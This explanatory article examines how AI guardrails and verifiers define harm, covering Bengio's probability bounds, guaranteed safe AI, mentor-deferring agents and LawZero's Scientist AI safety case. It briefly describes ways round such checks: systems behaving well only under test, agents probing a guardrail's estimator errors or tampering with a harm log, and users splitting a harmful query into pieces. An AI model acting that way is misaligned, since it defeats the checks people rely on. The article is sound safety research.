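# Defining harm for AI guardrails that estimate its probability and verifiers that check against a specification

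## Where a definition of harm enters a guardrail or a verifier

In most current AI safety practice, developers and outside experts test a system in many situations and correct the bad behaviour they find. A smaller body of research aims for a stricter approach that checks each action before it happens. A *guardrail* estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a *threshold*. A *verifier* looks for a proof that the action complies with a *safety specification*, or for a proven limit on the probability of a violation. The specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. Both methods need a definition of harm before they can work, and any assurance they offer covers only the harm that the definition describes.

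Researchers propose such checks partly because testing is a weak way to establish safety. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio calls today's safety tests spot checks. Failing one is informative, but passing one is weak evidence of safety, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may think of something the testers did not, and a system may recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. They compare the field with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade only after they had a better theory of why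 bridges stand.

### Proof before action

Engineers have proved properties of chips and critical software for decades. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed proof as the general means of controlling AI systems more capable than people. They argue that checking a proof takes little computation, even when finding it was very hard, and that no machine can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. People could therefore demand a proof of safety from a system that they neither understand nor trust. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this requirement into hardware, so that a DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof that the job is safe.

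A proof needs a specification, and writing it is the second of four steps in their plan, after discovering the required algorithms and before generating the code and its proof. They want humans to stay in charge of this step, with AI helping to make sure nothing desirable is missing, and they regard the code and the proof as the hard parts. That view is plausible for their early examples, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. It is much less obvious for "don't drive humanity extinct", which they mention as a complex requirement and then set aside in favour of easier ones.

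In May 2024 seventeen researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro among them, gathered this proposal and several related ones under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Dalrymple and colleagues define such a system by three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what follows from an action. Given the present state of the world and an action, it returns probabilities for the states that could come next, or a set of such probability distributions where the modeller is unsure.
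- The safety specification takes the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) together with the world model, and assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1. The number might be the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- The verifier computes that number, or puts a bound on it. The system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

The verifier can produce a full formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes exact as computation grows.

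A verifier needs a world model to check for harm because harm is an outcome. Without a world model, it can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that a chatbot never prints a certain string. Whether medical advice harms the person who receives it depends on facts about that person and about medicine, so the world model has to include those facts. The model must also be detailed enough for the specification to be written in its terms, so a specification cannot forbid pain if the model has no variable for it.

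Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a service that synthesises DNA and similar molecules. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the service to reject sequences that could go into pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and to accept sequences that are good for health. For each order, an AI agent has to show that the risk of a harmful application stays below a conservative bound. The architecture is clear enough, but the definition of harm leaves a lot unsettled, since many useful medicines damage health at the wrong dose. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, calling "harm" a vague predicate with edge cases on which people disagree. They rank specifications on a scale from none at all to a complete encoding of everything humans might want.

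### Estimating the risk of each action

The guardrail starts instead from uncertainty about how the world works. In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* identified being confidently wrong about harm as the mistake people most need a very capable system to avoid. Several explanations usually fit the same data, and ordinary training methods tend to settle on one and drop the rest. If a dropped explanation was true and predicted a disaster, the system will act without taking that risk into account.

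His remedy is to keep considering all the explanations. Each is a *theory*, one candidate world model among many. A theory starts with a prior weight, which is larger if its description is short. Data then change the weights. A theory's *posterior*, or updated weight, is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data. Theories that fit badly lose weight, and those that keep substantial weight are the plausible ones. If any plausible theory predicts that an action will cause major harm, the system should not take the action. The true theory is presumably among the plausible ones, so this rule would exclude any action that the true theory predicts will cause major harm.

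Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned this rule into a guardrail that runs every time an agent proposes an action. They explain it with a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If nine of ten equally credible members put the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 50 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. Using the highest estimate is safe whoever is right, but it makes the committee overly cautious. Real theories differ in credibility, so the guardrail searches for one that is plausible given the posterior and also assigns the action a high probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the harm probability under such a theory is an upper bound on the true one. The guardrail blocks the action if this bound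 is higher than a threshold, C.

The two designs are closely related, and Bengio and colleagues describe theirs in the terms of guaranteed safe AI. The weighted theories are the world model, a variable called harm is the specification, and the comparison with the threshold acts as the verifier. Choosing the threshold means choosing how much risk to accept, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally do through collective deliberation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version of the guardrail, which limits how far an answer may raise the predicted odds of harm above what they would be if the system gave no answer, instead of limiting the raw probability.

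### Three ways of supplying harm

In the guardrail's mathematics, harm is a variable H with two values: 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. This is the *specified harm*, the event that the system has instructions to count. For an agent in state s that considers action a, Bengio and colleagues give a formula for its probability under a single theory. Leaving out the agent's reward, which their version also sums over, it reads:

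P(H=1 | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H=1 | s′), summed over all next states s′

The factor P(s′ | s, a) is the theory's forecast of how likely the action is to lead to next state s′. The factor P_harm(H=1 | s′) is the definition of harm. It gives the probability that each possible next state counts as harmful. Accuracy in one factor does not correct an error in the other.

P_harm can come from three places. One is a *label observed in the data*. Each recorded state is marked according to whether harm occurred, P_harm is 1 or 0 to match, and the theories learn which actions lead to states marked as harmful. Nobody has to define harm in words. But Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent might reach states where harm occurs without being recorded. Bengio's February post objects more generally to having people label examples, because a system can too easily overfit them, learning their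 peculiarities instead of the idea behind them.

A second source is a *function over predicted states*, a rule someone writes that takes a description of a state and returns a probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues use one in a simulation where an agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms. They define harm as a reward above a fixed limit, which is enough for a toy example. The rule can also refer to things that nobody observes directly, such as the verdict that a group of wise humans would hypothetically give on an outcome, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

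Harm can also be defined by a sentence that the system interprets. A developer or a public body writes a sentence such as "do not injure people", and a language model works out how it applies to each predicted state. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the model's interpretation may be unreliable. Bengio prefers a more careful version, in which the system considers many formal readings of the sentence at once and weighs them as it weighs theories. The posterior then includes uncertainty about what the words mean, and a cautious guardrail can reject an action that is harmful under one reading even if other readings permit it. The 2024 paper's list of open problems includes how to turn a natural-language sentence into a variable with well-defined probabilities.

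That paper is somewhat inconsistent about how much definition the guardrail needs. Bengio and colleagues write that the developer does not have to write down a safety constraint, because a process that generates data about harm is enough, and they leave building that process to future work. Later they assume that "the notion of harm has been specified, possibly in natural language". The two statements are compatible if the first is about labels on data and the second is about sentences that describe harm. In both cases a person still decides what counts as harm, if only by choosing which incidents to log.

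### A hospital server

Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to delete old files from a server. The world model allows for three next states. Most likely, nothing of value is lost. There is a small chance that the deletion destroys medical records, and a smaller chance that a patient is injured because a doctor lacked information. One definition of harm counts every injury as harm and gives lost records a 0.5 probability of being harmful. A narrower definition counts only injuries.

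| Next state | Probability | P_harm, fuller definition | Contribution | P_harm, narrow definition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records lost | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient injured | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Risk of specified harm | | | **0.02** | | **0.01** |

With a threshold of 0.015, the guardrail blocks the deletion under the fuller definition and allows it under the narrow one, even though the forecasts are the same. Likewise, a verifier would fail to prove that the probability of specified harm is at most 0.015 under the fuller definition, but would produce a valid proof under the narrow one.

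More data about deletions would not help. They might raise the estimated chance of losing records from 0.02 to 0.03, but the narrow definition multiplies either number by zero. Data can correct the definition only if they carry information about harm, as labels do. A system that learns from the hospital's incident log may come to count lost records as harm if the log lists them, but if the log lists only injuries, the system will learn the narrow definition even though no one chose it.

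The 0.5 can mean two things. It might be the fraction of lost records that turn out to matter to somebody's care, or it might express doubt about what "harm" covers. Suppose the instruction was "avoid harm to patients", and the system gives equal weight to a reading on which losing a patient's records always counts as harm and another on which it never does. The risk is 0.03 on the strict reading and 0.01 on the lax one, so the average is still 0.02. A cautious guardrail uses the 0.03 instead of the average. At a threshold of 0.025, it would block a deletion that the averaging guardrail allows. This protection depends on the system giving the strict reading some weight.

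Somebody has to decide whether lost records count as harm, and the proposals differ on who writes the definition. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the process to drug approval and expect society to agree on the standards. Bengio mentions a democratic process, or an existing text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Montreal nonprofit LawZero's plain-language account of its 2026 design, the system's designers mark which outcomes are harmful.

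Checking the definition of harm is harder than checking the world model. If the model forecasts that 2 per cent of deletions will lose records and 10 per cent do, the hospital can find the error by counting. No similar count can show that 0.5 was the wrong value for P_harm, or that 0 was. Two candidate specifications can disagree about a case, as they do about the hospital deletion. Dalrymple and colleagues put some hope in AI systems that generate such cases, and in outside auditors who read and dispute the specification.

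*Actual harm*, written H*, is the event that the definition was meant to capture, so far as people agree on one. If the definition is wrong, it can fail to count some actual harm, which is then *uncovered harm*. In the hospital, if people agree that losing records can be a real harm, the narrow definition leaves it uncovered. A stricter threshold does not reliably solve this. At 0.005 the guardrail would block this deletion, but only because a patient might also be injured. A deletion that is certain to destroy the records but cannot injure anyone has a risk of exactly zero under the narrow definition, so it passes at every threshold.

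## What a bound on the probability of harm proves

The hospital example took as given a 2 per cent chance of losing records and a 1 per cent chance of injuring a patient. A working guardrail would have many theories, each with its own forecast, and would need to draw reliable conclusions about the true risk without knowing which theory is true. In the version of their guardrail paper that appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the guardrail can use its theories to compute an upper bound on the probability of harm. The true probability is no higher than this bound, or is higher only with some small probability.

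Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory is safe but too cautious. If every conceivable theory were included, at least one would assign a high probability of harm to any given action, so the highest estimate would always be close to 1. The guardrail has to exclude implausible theories without accidentally excluding the correct one. There are two main rules for doing this, one for independent data and one that also works when later data depend on earlier data.

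### Independent data

Proposition 3.3 assumes that the observations are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, like repeated tosses of the same coin. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It finds the theory with the largest product and takes that theory's harm probability as its estimate. Write D for the data, x for the action and its circumstances, τ* for the true theory and τ̃ for the theory with the largest product. Then, once there are enough data:

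P(H=1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H=1 | x, τ̃, D)

In the proof, the data tend to favour the true theory because it generated them. With probability 1, its posterior eventually becomes and stays larger than any rival's. If another theory then has the largest product, its posterior is smaller than the true theory's but its product is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as large too. If the true theory has the largest product, the two sides are equal.

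The proposition doesn't give the amount of data needed before the true theory leads for good, although Bengio and colleagues sketch how one could get a rate of convergence under extra assumptions. The person running the guardrail can't tell when that point has passed either, because a false theory can also lead for a while. After that point, the guardrail could use the leading theory's harm probability and skip the cautious search. The result is odd because the search is useful as insurance before that point, when the proposition guarantees nothing.

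### Data that depend on what came before

An agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions, and it acts differently as it learns. In this setting the true theory may never become the most probable one, so Proposition 4.5 requires only that it remain plausible.

Rank the theories by posterior. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail takes the highest harm probability among the plausible theories. The proposition says that if

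α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this highest value is at or above the true risk. The guarantee covers every time step and every action considered, so the developer does not spend a fresh δ on each decision.

The rule comes from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which used the same kind of set for a program that learns to act like a person, and proved that the set is likely to keep the true model of that person. Unlucky data can lower the posterior of the true theory, but are unlikely to lower it far. As long as the data come from that theory, 1 divided by its posterior does not rise on average from one observation to the next. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that a positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching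 20 times its starting value. So with probability at least 95 per cent, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below a floor of δ times its prior. Any theory with a posterior of at least α belongs to the plausible set, because the combined posterior it is compared with cannot exceed 1. If α is below the floor, then with that same probability the true theory stays in the set, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least the one the true theory predicts.

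A better proof would not allow a larger α, because the floor on the posterior cannot be raised in general. Bengio and colleagues show this with an example of two theories. The false theory predicts with certainty that the first observation will be a 1, while the true theory gives this a probability of δ. The two theories make identical predictions about every later observation. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05. In one run out of 20, the first observation is a 1, the posterior of the true theory drops to about 0.0005, and no later observation can raise it.

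### Three theories and one action

Suppose that three theories are left when an agent proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product | Share of posterior at or above its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The average harm probability, weighted by the posterior, is 0.036. Theory C has the largest product, so the rule from Proposition 3.3 gives 0.6. For the set rule, the plausible set at α = 0.1 contains A and B, and the estimate is 0.02. At α = 0.04 the set also contains C, and the estimate rises to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail would allow the action if it used the average or the set rule at α = 0.1, and would refuse it if it used the rule from Proposition 3.3 or the set rule at α = 0.04.

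At α = 0.1, the rule meant to be cautious gives a lower estimate than plain averaging. This is because it excludes theory C, while the average still gives that theory a weight of 1/20. A guardrail whose formula takes a maximum is therefore not necessarily cautious.

The guarantee holds only if α is small enough relative to the prior on the truth. If that prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005, so 0.1 and 0.04 are both far too large. At α = 0.0005, a theory with a posterior of one in two thousand is enough to push the estimate above the threshold and block an action. When the leading theory has a posterior of 0.70, as here, the set can contain up to 600 other theories, any one of which could do this.

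The product rule has the same problem when the data are dependent. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound for such data, which divides the largest product by δ times the prior on the truth. In the example, that is 0.03 divided by 0.0005, or 60, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, because that would require knowing which theory is true. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own version. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, which they say the developer will have to estimate. The 95 per cent in the guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of this estimate.

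### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features, which are either on or off, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that it has on, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by giving them equal weight. It prefers arms with high expected rewards, and learns about the list from the rewards it gets.

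Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the machine explode and ends the episode. The limit is the expected value of the best arm's average reward. The agent therefore tends to choose the arms most likely to cause an explosion, which is meant to resemble a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and tested four kinds of guardrail. Two followed the two propositions. A third used the average over the posterior, and the fourth, the "cheating" guardrail, had access to the hidden list and used the true risk.

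Even the cheating guardrail let many machines explode when the threshold was 0.1. The threshold applies to each pull separately, and 25 pulls with a risk of 0.1 each give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. A threshold of 0.01 per pull would still allow a 22 per cent chance. The propositions bound only the probability of harm from each action, not the probability of harm over a whole episode.

With α near 1, the set rule rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. Rejecting so few arms increased the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. With α near 0, the set rule rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. The rule from Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative, although its assumption of independent data does not hold here. At intermediate values of α, the set rule did roughly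 as well as the average, sometimes worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

That last result gives little reason to use the extra machinery, but the test also favoured averaging. The simulation draws the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the average over the posterior is as good a forecast as anyone can make without seeing the list. The case for caution is strongest when the prior is off, for instance when the correct committee member starts with too little credibility, and the simulation does not include that situation. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the middling values of α. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95 per cent guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005.

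A separate run checked how often the set rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The agent pulled arms at random, and neither a guardrail nor an explosion could stop it. For larger α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall figure came from the less dangerous arms, where overestimating the risk does little to prevent harm. Evaluations that count how often a guardrail errs on the safe side should therefore count the dangerous cases separately.

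The simulation cannot show the effects of a wrong definition of harm, because the guardrail uses the same formula for harm that makes the machine explode. An arm whose average reward is exactly at the real limit explodes half the time. If the cheating guardrail, which has full access to the hidden list, were given a limit two units too high, it would correctly estimate the probability of the specified harm at about 2 per cent and allow the arm at a threshold of 0.1.

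### What has to be true for the bounds to hold

Both propositions require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show how the first result can fail without this. The coin is fair, but the system gives weight only to two theories, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses go on, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other, and it never settles.

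*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the bound, objects mainly to this condition. It argues that the guarantee disappears entirely when the truth is missing, rather than weakening gradually. It also argues that checking the condition would mean checking that the system's world model is adequate wherever harm is at stake, which is the original safety problem.

The first charge is slightly too strong about prediction but correct about harm. With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the candidates closest to the true distribution, even when none is exactly right. But the best available theory for predicting the data can still be badly wrong about which actions are dangerous, especially if the data contain few accidents.

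The second charge needs amending, because a designer does not have to check for the truth if the list of candidates is so broad that the truth must be on it. Bengio assumes a "sufficiently broad prior" of this kind. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme version in which every computer program of a suitable type is a candidate, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. Suppose the true theory takes a program of just 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text. Its prior is then roughly 10⁻³⁰, and a 95 per cent guarantee needs an α of about 4 × 10⁻³². The designer can therefore escape the circularity, but only with a guardrail that takes into account theories with almost no credibility.

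The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues avoids the condition because its guarantee concerns harm as the ideal posterior would predict it from the available data, not harm under the unknown true theory. If the data do not reveal a hazard, the guarantee can hold while the hazard remains.

The set of theories must also be countable, meaning that one could in principle write them in a numbered list. A constant that can take any value on a continuous scale makes the set uncountable. Each exact value then usually has a prior of zero, and no α can be smaller than that. The designer can restrict the constant to values with a finite description, which still leaves many theories. For continuous families, mathematicians have shown that the posterior converges on the truth only in some well-behaved cases.

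The theorems also assume that the guardrail has the exact posterior, which is feasible to compute for 1,024 hidden lists but hopeless for theories of the real world. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate it. According to Bengio, more computing power would bring the approximation closer to the exact posterior without any new data, so safety could improve as machines become more powerful. That would be useful if it works, but the posterior would still be based on the same data.

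Four of the six open problems that the paper lists concern this step:

- The posterior has to be affordable to estimate.
- For every decision the guardrail also has to find the cautious theory, and approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.
- A complete theory of the world is too large to handle. Bengio and colleagues hope to work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before they take a risk.
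- A learned estimator makes mistakes, and an agent that proposes actions to it might learn where they are.

The other two problems are overcaution, to which the next part turns, and the interpretation of definitions written in ordinary language.

When a member of Bengio and colleagues' team presented the work on a forum for AI safety researchers, he described it as "maths plus some toy experiments". He expected readers to object that getting the posterior and the harm estimates is the hard part, and he agreed. He compared the ambition to "a safety case involving proofs", an argument for safety in which some steps are theorems and others are not.

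### The cost of being cautious

The propositions limit how far the guardrail can underestimate risk, but not how far it can overestimate it. A guardrail that rated every action as certain to cause harm would satisfy both inequalities but be useless. In the three-theory example, if theory A is true, the rule from Proposition 3.3 estimates a risk 600 times too high. More data would fix this case once the posterior of theory C fell below about one in 600. But Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

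How much refusals reduce performance depends a lot on what happens after them. In the bandit, rejecting every arm ends the episode. Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks a person instead, and the results look much better. Their toy example is a travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The program considers about half a million models of how the human agent decides, with α set at 10⁻¹⁴, and acts alone only as far as the plausible models agree. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the human an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about 12,300 of the steps in a run call for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4 per cent of those.

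This α is very cautious, and its downside is modest. However, the example is easy because the true model is on the list and each client's habits become clear quickly.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit overcaution in the guardrail too. They take the idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, which constructs an agent that assumes the worst among its plausible world models and defers to a mentor. The paper proves that the agent can still match the mentor's performance. It also proves that, with a probability as high as the designer likes, the agent never causes a type of event that has not happened before, if the event belongs to a chosen complexity class. This covers unprecedented bad events without anyone having to define "bad" mathematically for the agent. Cohen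 and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

Six years later, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) described a simpler design. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward as low as some large negative number, −L, is possible. After a long stretch of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. When its expected reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. It also hands over control at random in order to learn, with a probability of 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. They also prove that the agent never causes an event with a sufficiently simple description by its own choice unless a mentor has triggered that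 event before.

These results limit how much performance the agent can lose by being cautious, which the guardrail's bounds do not. They do so by replacing the definition of harm with precedent, which is an imperfect proxy. The agent is permitted to repeat anything harmful that a mentor has already done. The theorem may not cover a harm that takes a long description, and the agent has to wait for a mentor to try anything new and useful that has a short one. The proofs still assume that the true environment is one of a countable list of candidates with positive weight.

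### A safety constraint that nobody writes down

Bengio and colleagues hold that a process that generates data about harm can replace a written safety constraint. In the hospital, this might be a log in which somebody notes after each deletion whether harm followed. Each theory then includes its own prediction of when harm will be logged, and theories with wrong predictions lose weight.

Proposition 3.3 assumes that no two theories on the list make the same predictions about all observations, so it matters whether the data record harm. If they do not, two theories that predict the same log entries but disagree about which are harmful cannot both be on the list. Whoever drew up the list has already decided which entries count as harmful, and that decision is in effect a safety constraint.

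Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption, and its plausible set can keep both theories. Suppose one theory counts the loss of medical records as harm and the other does not, but both make the same predictions about everything the system will ever observe. If their prior weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio between them stays at one to nine however much data arrive. With a small enough α, the stricter theory remains in the plausible set and the guardrail keeps refusing to delete records. (The same applies to a theory about harm itself and a theory about what somebody records as harm, which differ if an agent can tamper with the log.) The set rule therefore protects against an uncertain definition, but the refusals never stop, even if the stricter reading is mistaken, because no observation counts against it. The protection also extends only to readings that had some prior weight.

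The variable H also has only two values. If the log marks both a bruise and a death as harm, both count as 1, and the same threshold applies to a 1 per cent risk of either. A developer who wants to treat them differently has to define separate events with separate thresholds, which again means deciding something about harm in advance.

The proofs do not depend on what H means. Proposition 3.3 is a special case of a lemma that Bengio and colleagues prove for any bounded, non-negative quantity that depends on the theory and the data. If H stood for rain tomorrow, both propositions would still hold by the same argument. They bound the probability of actual harm only if H is 1 in the cases that people would call harm, and that depends on whoever builds the log.

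## Harm as a list of outcomes marked by designers: the 2026 Scientist AI safety case

In LawZero's newer design, the designers define harm by marking certain outcomes as harmful, rather than leaving the definition to whoever keeps a log of incidents. Before the system answers a question, it estimates how likely those outcomes are if it answers and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if it estimates that answering would raise their probability too much.

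LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) makes a formal case, based on assumptions, for the safety of the Scientist AI design. The full paper, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, argues that training is very unlikely to produce a system that misjudges the risk of its own answers and so brings about the outcomes its designers marked as harmful. The argument works for some definitions of harm but fails for others, which include much ordinary harm.

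### Writing down the harmful event

The core of Scientist AI is the *predictor*, a network that takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that it is true. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement, but "Red is the best color" isn't because it expresses a preference. The specified harm, H, has to be a valid statement. Designers can join a list of harmful outcomes with "or" to make a single statement that is true if any of them happens.

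Whether an outcome is harmful can be a moral question, and some philosophers deny that moral claims are true or false. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem in their training data by recording contested claims as things somebody said. "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false whatever one thinks about morality. But they do not promise that the predictor will converge on moral truth, so designers have to name the events that count as harmful instead of writing "something bad happens" and expecting the predictor to work out what is bad.

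Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that humans should make, and they do not try to judge whether designers have chosen well. They think a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their safety case can rely on a weaker definition because training never rewards the predictor for causing or avoiding H.

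That point is fair for the predictor, but weaker when the guardrail screens a different AI that does pursue goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as jailbreaks get past safeguards now. He proposes that the system estimate how far it can trust its own probabilities and reject an action when it can't trust them. This helps with bad estimates but not with harms that H leaves out, because the guardrail can be correctly confident that the probability of H is low even when an action would cause one of those harms.

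### Comparing an answer with no answer

LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who submits a statement about making a poison: that steps X, Y and Z will yield five grams or more of a deadly toxin. The check has three steps:

1. The predictor estimates that the statement has a 55 per cent chance of being true. The number should still be accurate after its release, since a published price forecast, for example, can move the price. If several numbers pass this test, the surrounding code, called the *scaffold*, may choose the one with the lowest risk of H.
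2. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the scaffold releases this number, and again if it releases nothing. In the example, the first probability is 30 per cent.
3. The scaffold compares the two and returns "noprediction" if the excess reaches a threshold.

The comparison uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

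excess = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the probability of H with the answer and p₀ the probability without it. A negative excess counts as zero.

LawZero gives no baseline for the toxin. If the user has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm without an answer and a 30 per cent chance with one, the excess is about 3.75, because the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 42. If the chance without an answer is already 25 per cent, the excess is only about 0.25. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail withholds the answer in the first case and releases it in the second, although the risk after release is 30 per cent in both.

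The table shows how much risk a threshold of 1 allows at different baselines.

| Probability of harm with no answer | Highest probability allowed with the answer | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.017 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 47.5% | 22.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |

Bengio and colleagues measure risk above a baseline so that the test counts only the risk the system's own output adds. They measure this excess in log-odds, which makes the test strict about rare harms and lenient about harms that are already fairly likely. Subtracting the baseline probability would also isolate the added risk, but it would treat an extra five percentage points the same at every baseline. Log-odds are better at catching small increases in the risk of a catastrophe. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is an excess of 4.6 in log-odds, but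 a difference of only 0.01 percentage points.

A low baseline also helps when the wording of H is ambiguous. The predictor averages over the readings it finds plausible, whereas the 2025 guardrail searched for a cautious theory. Suppose the toxin answer raises the risk from 1 to 30 per cent on one reading of H and leaves it at 1 per cent on another. If the first reading has a weight of 10 per cent, the average risk is 3.9 per cent and the excess is 1.39, so the guardrail still withholds the answer.

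Adding outcomes to the list of harms can weaken the test. Suppose the designers add an outcome that is independent of the toxin and has a 50 per cent chance of happening whatever the system does. With the 1 per cent baseline for the toxin, the probability that at least one listed outcome happens is 50.5 per cent without the answer and 65 per cent with it. The excess falls from 3.75 to 0.60, so the guardrail releases the answer. Designers can avoid this by testing each outcome separately.

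The choice of baseline also builds in the assumption that giving no answer is safe. If a doctor asks for the antidote to a poison, refusing has an excess of zero by definition, because the guardrail would be comparing a refusal with itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs some conservative default action to fall back on. (The next part takes up the general dispute over baselines.)

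### When a predictor counts as dangerous

The guardrail compares releasing each answer with withholding only that answer, with all earlier answers still released. A patient user can exploit this by splitting the toxin question into 15 smaller ones. If each answer adds 0.25 to the log-odds of harm, together they raise the risk from 1 to 30 per cent, though each increase is well below a threshold of 1.

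The safety case therefore sets a second limit, on the whole deployment. It limits how much more probable H can be when the guardrailed system handles every query than when the system never answers. A *dangerous predictor* is one that exceeds this limit. Whether a predictor is dangerous depends on H, so the same network can be dangerous under one definition of harm but not under another.

The total risk can exceed the second limit even when the risk of each answer is limited. So Bengio and colleagues have to assume that a guardrail using a perfect predictor would keep the total within that limit, or check this for each deployment. They suggest giving the system a fixed amount of risk to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

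Both probabilities in the definition come from the ideal posterior, which can differ from the truth. If a compound is poisonous but the data contain no evidence of this, a predictor that matches the posterior exactly will release the instructions for making it and still count as safe under the definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

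### The theorem and its two factors

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from the ideal posterior. Their main theorem then states that at every step of training

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. For example, if at most one in a billion random predictors in each band were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over bands. Showing that C and R are small is difficult, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither can be computed directly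 in practice.

LawZero argues that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Without this rule, a system trained to predict well might act to make its predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To prevent this, training scores the predictor against a fixed dataset, and engineers may not use outcomes after deployment even to choose between saved versions of the network.

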